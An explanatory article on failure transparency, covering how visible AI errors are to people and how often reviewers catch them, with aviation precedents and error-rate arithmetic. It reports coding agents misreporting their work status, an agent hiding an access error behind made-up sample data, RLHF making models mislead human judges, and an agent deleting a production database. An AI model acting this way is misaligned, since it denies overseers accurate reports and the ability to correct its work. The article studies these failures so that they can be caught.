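# Failure transparency in joint work with AI: how visible AI errors are, and whether people catch them

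## What it means for an AI failure to be visible or hidden

Failure transparency is how easily a person working with an AI system can tell that it has failed, while there is still time to correct the failure. People now check a lot of work they did not do themselves, such as code that an AI agent wrote or a diagnosis that a program proposed. How well they catch errors depends on who is checking and on whether wrong results look different from right ones.

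A programmer working on a business's member billing asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits program files on its own, for a function that calculates each member's total. The function should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's function treats refunds as cancellations and ignores them, so a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund gets a total of $40 instead of zero. The function still passes all the supplied checks, a set of small automatic tests that the code has to pass before anyone can hand it over. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted this defect for an experiment with programmers. They also planted a cruder version of the function, which returns an empty result even when it receives valid charges and fails the checks at once.

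Both functions are wrong. The empty result is a visible failure: it comes with a sign that the person can see without searching for it, in this case a failed test. The missing refund is a silent failure, a wrong or incomplete result that arrives looking like a correct one, with no error message, failed check or admission. (Engineers of dependable systems use "silent" differently, for a component that stops delivering anything at all. Here the output does arrive, and that is the trouble with it.)

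The phrase "failure transparency" has two other established uses. In the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), an early set of governance principles, it is the name of the seventh principle, which is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. In distributed computing, the phrase means nearly the reverse of what it means here. *Failure Transparency in Stateful Dataflow Systems (Technical Report)* (Veresov, Spenger and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a system that masks its faults so well that users can ignore them.

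Visibility in this sense depends on what the person could see, not on how they reacted. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by the user's reaction instead. They had an AI model label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and counted a failure as invisible when the user gave no overt indication of a problem. They found that 79% of the failures were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. But under their definition, an error message that the user ignored would count as invisible, and some of the silent users may have spotted the mistake and closed the window. The most common pattern in their data was a conversation that stopped with the user's goal unmet. They also had four newer models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the old prompts. Failure rates fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and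 most of the remaining failures were still labeled invisible, even though no user had read the new answers and could have reacted to them. The figures are good evidence that complaints are a poor guide to how often an AI fails, but they do not show how many of those failures a careful reader could have seen.

### That, where and why

A person may not know three separate things about a failure: that it has occurred, where it is, and why it happened. In the billing case, the programmer may not know that some totals are wrong. If the programmer finds out, perhaps because a member complains, they may still not know which line of code causes the error. Even after finding the line, they may not know why the agent wrote it that way. The request may have been loosely worded, or the agent may have copied a pattern common in its training data.

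People often know one of these without knowing the others. A failed test shows that something is wrong and may narrow down where, but it usually doesn't reveal the cause. The programmer can fix the refund line without learning why the agent got it wrong, so knowing that an error exists and where it is matters most for stopping it before it does damage. Knowing why it happened matters more to whoever has to prevent the next one, and it is what the Asilomar principle calls for. In long outputs, finding the error can take nearly all the work. A reader who knows that one of two hundred citations in a report is false may have to look up all two hundred to find it.

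An explanation of the model's reasoning may reveal nothing about whether there is a fault, where it is or what caused it. Suppose the agent notes in the billing function that it grouped the charges by member and added up those that still stand. That description fits a correct function as well as the faulty one, so it doesn't help a reader tell which one they have. A fuller note might mention that the function skips both refunds and cancellations. The evidence would then be on the screen, but it would look like a design decision, and only someone who checked it against the billing rules would see a mistake. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for designing human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from earlier research that neither explainability nor transparency guarantees that people understand a system or intervene reliably. Conversely, a system whose workings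 nobody understands could still have high failure transparency if an alarm went off each time it was wrong.

An agent's account of its own work can also be false. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 16,118 episodes, taken from 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work, for instance by declaring success too early. The episodes include only breakdowns that developers noticed and objected to in the chat, so the percentage doesn't show how often agents misreport overall.

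A false report can hide a failure that would otherwise be visible. If a test fails but the agent's summary records a pass, a developer who reads only the summary cannot distinguish it from a real pass. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a remedy from Hasan and Biswas's earlier work on coding agent safety, which is to tie each status report to the record of commands the agent ran, the file changes and checks on the system's state.

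### The steps of catching an error

Between an error and its correction lie five steps, and a person can fail at any of them.

1. **Suspect.** The person has some reason to think that the output might be wrong. A visible failure supplies the reason. With a silent failure it has to come from somewhere else, such as experience with refunds, or a habit of checking everything.
2. **Look.** The person spends time on the part of the work where the error could be. Rerunning the example that came with the task is a form of looking, but it goes over ground that the checks have already covered.
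3. **Obtain diagnostic evidence.** This is a test result, source or observation that would come out differently if the suspected error were present. A test with a cancelled charge is relevant to billing and still useless here, because the faulty function handles cancellations correctly. A test with an approved charge and an equal refund for the same member is diagnostic.
4. **Interpret it.** The test returns $40. The programmer has to realise that it should have returned zero. Someone who takes the total to mean "everything ever charged" will see $40 and be satisfied.
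5. **Correct.** The programmer changes the refund rule and runs the test again, since a repair can be wrong too.

The order of the steps can vary. A programmer who reads the code line by line may find the skipped refund without having suspected a problem, and the line itself is then the evidence. But the later steps still depend on the earlier material, since a test result has to exist before anyone can interpret it.

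Gaube and colleagues break the process down slightly differently. In their framework, monitoring succeeds only if cues are available and the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly. Intervention then requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. This framework covers two problems that don't show up in the billing case, because the programmer has plenty of time and full control of the file. A cue can arrive too late to be useful, and a person can recognise an error but lack permission to override it.

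The third step is where a passing check misleads most easily, and a little probability shows why. How far a result should change a person's mind depends on how much more likely the result is if the error is present than if it is absent:

odds of the error after the result = odds before × P(result if the error is present) ÷ P(result if the error is absent)

Suppose a programmer gives the refund error odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The supplied checks pass whether or not the function handles refunds properly, so the probability of a pass is 1 in both cases. The ratio of those probabilities is 1, and the programmer's estimate should stay at 10% however many times the checks are run. If the programmer then runs the test with the equal refund and gets zero, the ratio is 0, because the faulty function would never return zero on that input. This result rules out the refund error. The supplied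 checks are still excellent evidence against the empty-result defect, which would have made them fail. Passing a test is evidence only against errors that the test could have found, and the word "passed" does not show which errors those are.

### Measuring what people catch

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the person notices and rejects or corrects. Studies differ on which of the five steps counts as catching an error. Dissanayake and colleagues count a defect only when the participant has fixed it, while other researchers count an error once the person flags it. Counting flagged errors will usually give a higher rate, since some people recognise a fault but fail to repair it.

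To calculate a catch rate, a researcher has to know how many errors there were, including those everybody missed. Records of ordinary work seldom contain that number, so many experiments use planted errors, which are known mistakes put into AI output to measure whether reviewers find them. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted writing, 639 participants reviewed text with 12 planted errors, including fabricated citations and logical fallacies. The mean catch rate was 53.9%.

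Reviewers can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is approving an AI output that is wrong. A needless rejection is refusing, or pointlessly altering, an output that was right. A catch rate means little without a figure for needless rejections, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches 100% of the errors. For this reason, the study of student writing took false positives into account when it compared groups.

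Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, combines the two kinds of mistake and can hide a large change in either. For example, two reviewers might each judge 100 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong and 80 are right.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught (of 20) | 16 | 10 |
| False acceptances | 4 | 10 |
| Needless rejections (of 80) | 8 | 2 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 88 | 88 |
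| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |

Both reviewers are right 88% of the time, but Reviewer B misses two and a half times as many errors as Reviewer A and makes up for it by raising few false alarms. B may be the better reviewer for advertising slogans but is dangerous for drug doses, and the accuracy figure doesn't show that risk.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence, offers a way to pull the two apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for oversight. It separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, how much evidence of an error the person wants before reporting one. With H for the catch rate and F for the share of correct outputs that the person needlessly rejects, the usual measures are

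d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along the bell curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A larger c means that the person demands stronger evidence before rejecting anything. For Reviewer A, with H = 0.80 and F = 0.10, d′ is about 2.1 and c about 0.2. For Reviewer B, with H = 0.50 and F = 0.025, d′ is about 2.0 and c about 1.0. The two are almost equally good at telling right from wrong. What separates them is the standard of proof, and that calls for a different remedy: training B to recognise errors better would address something that B can already do about as well as A.

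Help from an AI can change which mistakes people make without a significant change in their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had different kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their threshold c was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower when an explanation came with the recommendation. A "hit" in this experiment is a theme found, not an AI error caught, so the study does not measure how often people catch AI errors.

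An average over all cases can also hide what happens in the few where the AI is wrong. *The message matters*, a paper on cancer screening, reviews earlier experiments with software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. When the software marked a cancer correctly, readers missed fewer cancers. When it failed to mark one, or marked the wrong place, readers missed more than they did without the software. If the software is usually right, the gains outnumber the losses and the average improves, even as people become worse at catching its mistakes. Judging whether human review works as a safeguard therefore requires looking at the cases where the AI failed.

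### Counting the errors that escape

The catch rate is a proportion, and harm depends on numbers. The number of errors that remain after human review is

escaped errors = outputs × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The formula optimistically assumes that reviewers fix every error they catch and add none of their own. It also shows that many errors can get through even with a decent catch rate if the AI produces enough work.

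The catch rate in the formula is an average over very different kinds of errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 10% are wrong. Of those 100 errors, 60 are visible and 40 are silent. Reviewers catch 90% of the visible errors and 30% of the silent ones.

- Visible: 60 × 0.90 = 54 caught, 6 escape.
- Silent: 40 × 0.30 = 12 caught, 28 escape.

The reviewers catch 66 of the 100 errors and miss 34, which matches the formula (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.34 = 34). Silent failures make up 40% of all the errors but 82% of the missed ones. Catching every visible failure would have stopped only six more errors.

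There are three main explanations for why people miss AI errors. The system may hide the failure, so that what the person sees looks no different from a correct result. People may stop checking, either from complacency (monitoring a machine less because it has usually been right) or from automation bias (tending to adopt a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves). Or the AI's answer may lead the person's own judgement to the same mistake, so that even someone who examines the case ends up agreeing with it.

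## The view that people miss errors because the system hides them

One explanation for missed errors is that the system hides them. On this view, the programmer in the billing example approves the wrong function because the screen looks the same as it would for a correct one, and a more careful programmer would often approve it too. If that is right, urging reviewers to be careful will do little, and developers need to change what their systems show people.

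### Automation without feedback

The argument comes from aviation and predates modern AI. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) tried to explain why automatic equipment, which had helped make flying safer, also left crews poorly prepared when something went wrong. He blamed missing feedback, while critics at the time blamed too much automation. The equipment worked well in normal conditions but gave the crew little information about what it was doing, so when conditions exceeded its abilities, the crew had to take over without knowing the current situation.

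In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The loss would have pulled the plane to the right and alerted the crew, but the autopilot kept correcting for the pull until it could do no more. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The two arrangements are much alike for the captain, who isn't flying in either case. But a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably have said so, and the crew would have looked for the reason. Norman also describes a 1979 crash that involved no automatic equipment. The captain of a commuter plane became incapacitated while landing on Cape Cod, and the first officer didn't realise because this captain hardly ever answered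 callouts anyway. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the planes hit the ground.

Norman suggests that designers leave feedback out partly because the automation works without it, so a device that does its job looks finished. Only the people who have to step in when the device fails need to know what it has been doing.

Norman concedes that the information was available. An autopilot of this kind turns the pilots' own control wheel, so the crew could have seen it move. In a fuel leak that a crew reported in 1987, the wheel had turned steadily to one side as the plane grew unbalanced, but the pilots noticed this only after another crew member had spotted an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal re-creation of that flight in a NASA simulator, and the second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the accident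 report. Norman argues that a slowly turning wheel is a poor cue in a busy cockpit, though a critic could say that these crews failed to look. The simulator flight supports Norman's explanation, but a single informal run cannot settle the matter.

The human-factors researchers David Woods and Nadine Sarter broadened the evidence for this argument in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), which draws on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. They describe cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent" and examine what they call automation surprises, in which the crew believes the system will do one thing and it does another. The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews generally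 discovered these misunderstandings when the plane did something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than from the displays that reported the automation's state. Sometimes they discovered them too late.

Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish the availability of data from its "observability", which depends on how much mental work it takes to interpret the data. A good display helps people notice things they were not looking for. The turning wheel was available but barely observable, and so is one warning in a thousand-line log. Adding an alarm for every past accident would make more data available but make it harder for the crew to pick out what matters.

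*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes the same danger in more autonomous systems. A system can act correctly according to its own model of the world when that model doesn't match the world, and have no way to detect the mismatch. Woods (2025), in seminar slides, applies the point to AI agents and expects larger consequences as people delegate more authority to more capable software.

### How an AI failure stays hidden

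When an autopilot fails, the plane's movement eventually shows it. A language model produces text or code, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. People who don't understand a topic often write about it badly, so a teacher can treat a student's muddled paragraph as a warning. If a model's wrong answers are as polished as its right ones, polish is no evidence of whether an answer is correct, and readers who take it as a good sign will be misled.

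Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of publicly documented incidents, describe a report that the consultancy Deloitte used AI tools to prepare for an Australian government department, for A$440,000. The report contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. An invented reference has an author, a year and a journal just as a real one does, so a reader has to look it up to tell the difference.

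Fluent writing can even cover up an error message. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents failures in a personal-assistant system that runs scheduled jobs and sends its owner the results. In one case, a malformed character in some collected text made a request fail, and a logging mistake passed the error messages to the next step as material to analyse. The language model at that step, which had instructions to look for themes, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The user received the analysis in a routine digest, with no sign that anything had failed.

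An agent can also hide a problem by working around it. Suppose the agent in the billing example cannot open the table of real charges. It makes up a small sample table, runs the function on that, gets sensible totals and reports that the function works. The report may be true of the sample, but the programmer never sees the access error, which would have shown that the function had not yet been tested on a real refund. The autopilot masked the failing engine in much the same way, by correcting for it. The agent could avoid most of the problem by telling the programmer that it substituted sample data.

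Ordinary program code can also hide errors. A weekly job in Wu's system was supposed to use a language model to write a review. When the model failed to answer, fallback code filled the review with leftover headings, and the job's status file recorded that the model had written it. The reviews looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

Omissions are even harder to spot, because there is no wrong line to notice. To find an omission, the reviewer has to compare the output with a separate list of what it should contain. If the programmer had also asked the billing agent to handle members who share an account, and the agent had left that out, every line of the function could still be correct.

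Wu describes a daily analysis job that the developers had finished, tested and registered, but that never ran because nobody had added the line that scheduled it. A job that never starts writes no log, so there was no error to find. The longest silent failure in the study lasted 60 days and involved a backup that kept failing because the operating system denied it access. The same restriction blocked the tools Wu used to diagnose the problem, so they returned nothing, and this was recorded as normal.

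### What training on human approval removes

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the language model towards outputs that should score well. When raters notice an error, they mark the output down, and training makes errors of that kind rarer. Raters don't mark outputs down for errors they overlook, so this training does most to remove the errors that people would have caught anyway.

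The invented example has 1,000 outputs, with 60 visible errors and 40 silent ones. Suppose training removes 90% of the visible errors and 30% of the silent ones, and reviewers catch the same share of each kind as before.

| | Errors before training | Escaped before | Errors after training | Escaped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 60 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Silent | 40 | 28 | 28 | 19.6 |
| Total | 100 | 34 | 34 | 20.2 |
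| Catch rate | | 66% | | 41% |

The catch rate falls from 66% to about 41% because a larger share of the remaining errors are hard to catch. Yet the number of errors that escape also falls, from 34 to about 20. A manager who saw only the catch rate might wrongly conclude that the reviewers had become careless or that the AI had become more dangerous.

The example's percentages are made up, so it isn't evidence about any real system. The drop in escaped errors also assumes that the amount of work stays the same and that training replaces each error it removes with a correct output. If the better AI led the organisation to produce about 70% more output, as many errors would escape as before. Training might also replace some visible errors with silent ones. If it did this to about 20 of the 54 visible errors it removed, the drop would disappear.

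*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks to test whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a program. The researchers further trained a model for each task with RLHF. People then judged outputs from before and after that training without knowing which was which.

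Thirty-five experienced readers judged the QuALITY answers, with three minutes and access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes each, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had already dropped applicants who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

RLHF barely improved the share of correct outputs, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. On problems the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. These are rises of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points (written as percentages in the paper's summary), or about 60% relative to the starting rates. The rise was similar, from 46.7% to 70.2%, for a second version of the reading model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where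 users choose the better of two answers.

The change came from the errors themselves, not from people making less effort. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. In one such case, the program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier model's program, which reviewers rejected more easily, passed 58.3%. The later programs were also more tangled, so reviewers who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. In the reading task, the earlier model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent,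 including those based on invented evidence.

Nobody had instructed the model to mislead anyone. The researchers also ran the training with a reward for correctness instead of a proxy for approval. Correctness improved, and reviewers' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less. That points to the original reward as the cause. It missed the same errors as the reviewers, and training pushed the model toward those errors.

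The models in the experiment are now outdated. Each had 7 billion parameters and came from the generation of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The time limits also matter, because three minutes is very short for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and readers without a time limit had supplied the answer key for the same questions. Wen and colleagues list the question and the answer options as the reading model's training input, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model had no text to check for the answer, so training could improve little except its argument.

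The programming result has a further weakness, because its reward did not come from people. In a pilot, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward agreed with the reviewers' verdicts nearly as well as the reviewers agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). But rewarding a model for passing two easy tests is likely to produce programs that pass easy tests and fail hard ones. The study is strong evidence that optimising for a weak check can hide errors from people who rely on similar checks. How far this happens in current products depends on what their developers reward.

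### Hidden failures in ordinary use

Potts and Sudhof made the largest count of hidden failures in everyday use, and found that 79% of 62,557 failures were invisible. Two of the most common patterns fit the account above: confident wrong answers that the user accepted, and competent answers to a question the user hadn't asked. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. That also fits, since a programmer can run the code and see it fail, although programmers may also be more expert or more inclined to complain.

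However, the 79% is a poor measure of how hard failures are to notice, because it includes failures that users simply didn't object to. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to object in the chat. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible drops to 50%.

The labels are uncertain. AI models first tagged each conversation with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration", and the labelers then worked from a short report of those tags instead of the conversation. Two AI labelers agreed on the type of failure 94% of the time with this method and 86% of the time when they read the conversations directly. The higher agreement does not show that the labels were more accurate, because two readers of the same summary are likely to agree even if the summary is wrong. Agreement on whether a conversation contained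 a factual error was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures compare AI models with each other, so mistakes that the models share would not show up in them.

The same problem affects the rerun with newer models, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was both the labeler and one of the four models tested. If it failed to recognise an error when writing an answer, it might well have missed the same error when grading that answer.

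Wu's study has far fewer cases but traces each one to its cause. It covers 22 incidents over eight weeks in 2026, in a system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, while the automatic checks mostly kept passing. Sixty-seven of those checks had been running empty commands for months and could not have failed. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them. Checks added afterwards blocked 13 of the 15 from recurring in the same form.

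People found about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that had not arrived. The tests did not detect these failures, but an attentive reader who knew what to expect could sometimes notice them.

Wu included only silent failures that somebody eventually found. The collection leaves out errors that the tests caught, which makes the tests look worse than they are. It also leaves out errors that nobody has noticed yet. The incidents all come from one system with one unusually attentive owner. Wu and the AI model Claude, which helped build the system and drafted the paper, classified the incidents without an independent check.

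Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 overlapping types of failure. In 152 incidents, or 22%, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 38, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do. One of the undetected errors came from Lovable, a service whose agent builds web applications. The agent wrote a reversed access check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

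These counts do not show how common each kind of failure is, because they come from public reports, which favour severe and newsworthy cases. Such reports rarely include failures that nobody noticed, so hidden failures probably look rarer than they are.

Hidden errors do not explain every case in the same collection. In 60 incidents, the failure was visible, but people had no real chance to stop it. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another case, a fatal Tesla crash, the driver had been using Autopilot regularly for months. On his last trip, it was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Norman later added a similar point to his own argument, writing in an essay on self-driving cars that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly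 all the work, because the people supervising it become complacent.

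## The view that people stop checking machines that are usually right

The driver in the Tesla crash received thirteen warnings, so a lack of signals cannot explain why he didn't act. Cases like this support the view that the fault lies in attention and incentives. Someone who supervises a reliable machine finds nothing wrong day after day, and checking takes effort that could go elsewhere. So they check less, and when the machine fails, they miss evidence they could have found.

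### The ironies of automation

The best-known version of the argument is in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) about the control rooms of industrial plants. Designers often automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks that nobody could automate, including watching the machine for faults.

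Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace the person watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm itself breaks, and operators do not monitor equipment well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

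Bainbridge's more serious irony is that a company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If the machine works too fast to follow, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems "should fail obviously", which is close to Norman's remedy. Obvious failures help both inattentive operators and those with poor displays.

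In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments of the following decades and argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. In their account, complacency appears when people have several things to do at once. An operator who steers by hand while a machine monitors the engines gives more attention to the steering and less to the engines. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and bias among experts as well as beginners, so simple carelessness or inexperience is a poor explanation.

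### Missed events in simulated cockpits

The classic experiments on these errors come from flight simulators. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied pilots who were used to highly computerised cockpits. The pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays similar to a Boeing 747-400's, and the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway. They may have had some reason to, since ignoring a real fire is far riskier than shutting down a healthy engine.

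A later experiment, described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Each of 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. While following a moving target with a joystick, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

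Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups had the same gauges and map, so differences in what the display showed cannot explain the gap. This makes the result the best evidence in this section that a mostly reliable machine can stop people from noticing what is plainly visible.

The aided students also followed the aid's wrong instructions in an average of 3.92 of six cases, or 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. These commission errors are harder to interpret, because a student may have skipped the gauge or looked at it and believed the aid instead.

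Excessive faith in the aid does not explain the results, since the students guessed on average that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Although the aid made them much worse at catching its failures, they still did better overall than the students without it, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events against 83.7. However, they were students working for course credit, and missing a gauge harmed no one.

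### Why rare errors are harder to find

People miss more errors when errors are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping objects, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

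People who seldom find anything may give up each search sooner. They may also demand stronger evidence before they report a find, and a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should do exactly that. If an error and a correct output look equally likely from the evidence at hand, and only one output in fifty is wrong, the best guess is that this one is fine. In terms of signal detection theory, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is

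c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong and d′ is how well the reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the formula gives these results:

| Wrong outputs | Threshold c | Catch rate | Correct outputs needlessly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1.9 | 17% | 0.2% |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. The catch rate falls from 84% to 17% only because the reviewer has adjusted to how rare errors are.

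The formula gives equal weight to a missed error and a needless rejection. If a missed error is instead 49 times as bad as a needless rejection, the best threshold at a 2% error rate returns to zero and the catch rate returns to 84%. An organisation that wants to catch rare errors therefore has to accept many false alarms, in this example on 16% of correct outputs.

### A better AI and less effort

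If reliability makes people inattentive, a better AI should make them check less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua could score each decision as right or wrong. The recruiters earned their usual hourly wage plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

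Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters judged four applications alone and eight more for practice with whatever help they had, learning after each whether they had been right. The remaining 32 applications counted. Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application, so the website could record how much they looked at and for how long.

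Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application, clicked more and followed the AI's advice less often than those with the 85% AI. They were also significantly more accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Their decisions were right more often too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The accuracy result is better known than it should be. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) reads the results table as showing 72.3% correct decisions with no AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, which says recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with no AI, although the experiment found that they did better.

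The better AI would have scored 85% alone, but the recruiters who used it scored 74.4%, so they must have overruled at least 12% of its correct recommendations, even if they never corrected a wrong one. As Collins points out, they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Collins also doubts that the accuracy difference would replicate, because it only just reached significance and the instructions described the two AIs in different words as well as different numbers (one had made "a few mistakes", the other "some mistakes"). Collins thinks the difference in time and effort, which matters most here, is more likely to replicate.

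Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how a better machine could lower joint accuracy. A recruiter receives a signal about a candidate from the machine and can spend an amount of effort, C, to learn the truth. Looking is worthwhile only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter looks further when the signal puts that probability at 70%, but when the signal puts it at 93%, the recruiter accepts the candidate without looking and is wrong 7% of the time. A more precise machine sends more strong signals, so the recruiter looks less often. A display of high confidence can reduce effort in a similar way. The recruiter and machine together make no mistakes if the machine is useless, because the recruiter always looks, or if it is perfect, but they make some if it is anywhere in between.

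This result depends on the assumption that a recruiter who looks always finds the truth. The real recruiters were right only 72% of the time without help. When people know less than the machine, extra effort can lead them to override good advice.

### When a check is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a general condition for when checking pays. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability of an error, d the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one, L the loss that catching it would prevent, and c the cost of checking. (This c is a cost, not the threshold in signal detection theory.)

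Suppose that 2% of an AI's outputs are wrong, an undetected error costs $1,000, and checking an output costs $5. If a check catches 40% of errors, its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.40 × $1,000 = $8, which is more than it costs. If it catches only 20%, the benefit falls to $4, which is less than it costs. A check breaks even when it catches 25% of errors.

Hidden failures therefore also give people less reason to check. A programmer who has learned that rereading an agent's code seldom turns up anything has good reason to reread less of it. A manager may think the programmer is lazy when the underlying problem is that the available check is poor. In the billing example, rerunning the supplied tests cannot expose the refund error, so it is not worth doing. The test with an equal charge and refund is certain to expose the error, so at the same prices its benefit is 20 against a cost of 5.

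Improvements in the AI also make checking less worthwhile. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, a check that reveals 40% of errors is worth only 4 per output, less than the 5 it costs. A sensible reviewer then stops checking, and the catch rate drops from 40% to zero. Yet in 1,000 outputs, 10 errors now escape instead of 12, and the organisation saves 5,000 in checking costs. The organisation is better off, although the catch rate alone would suggest that oversight had collapsed.

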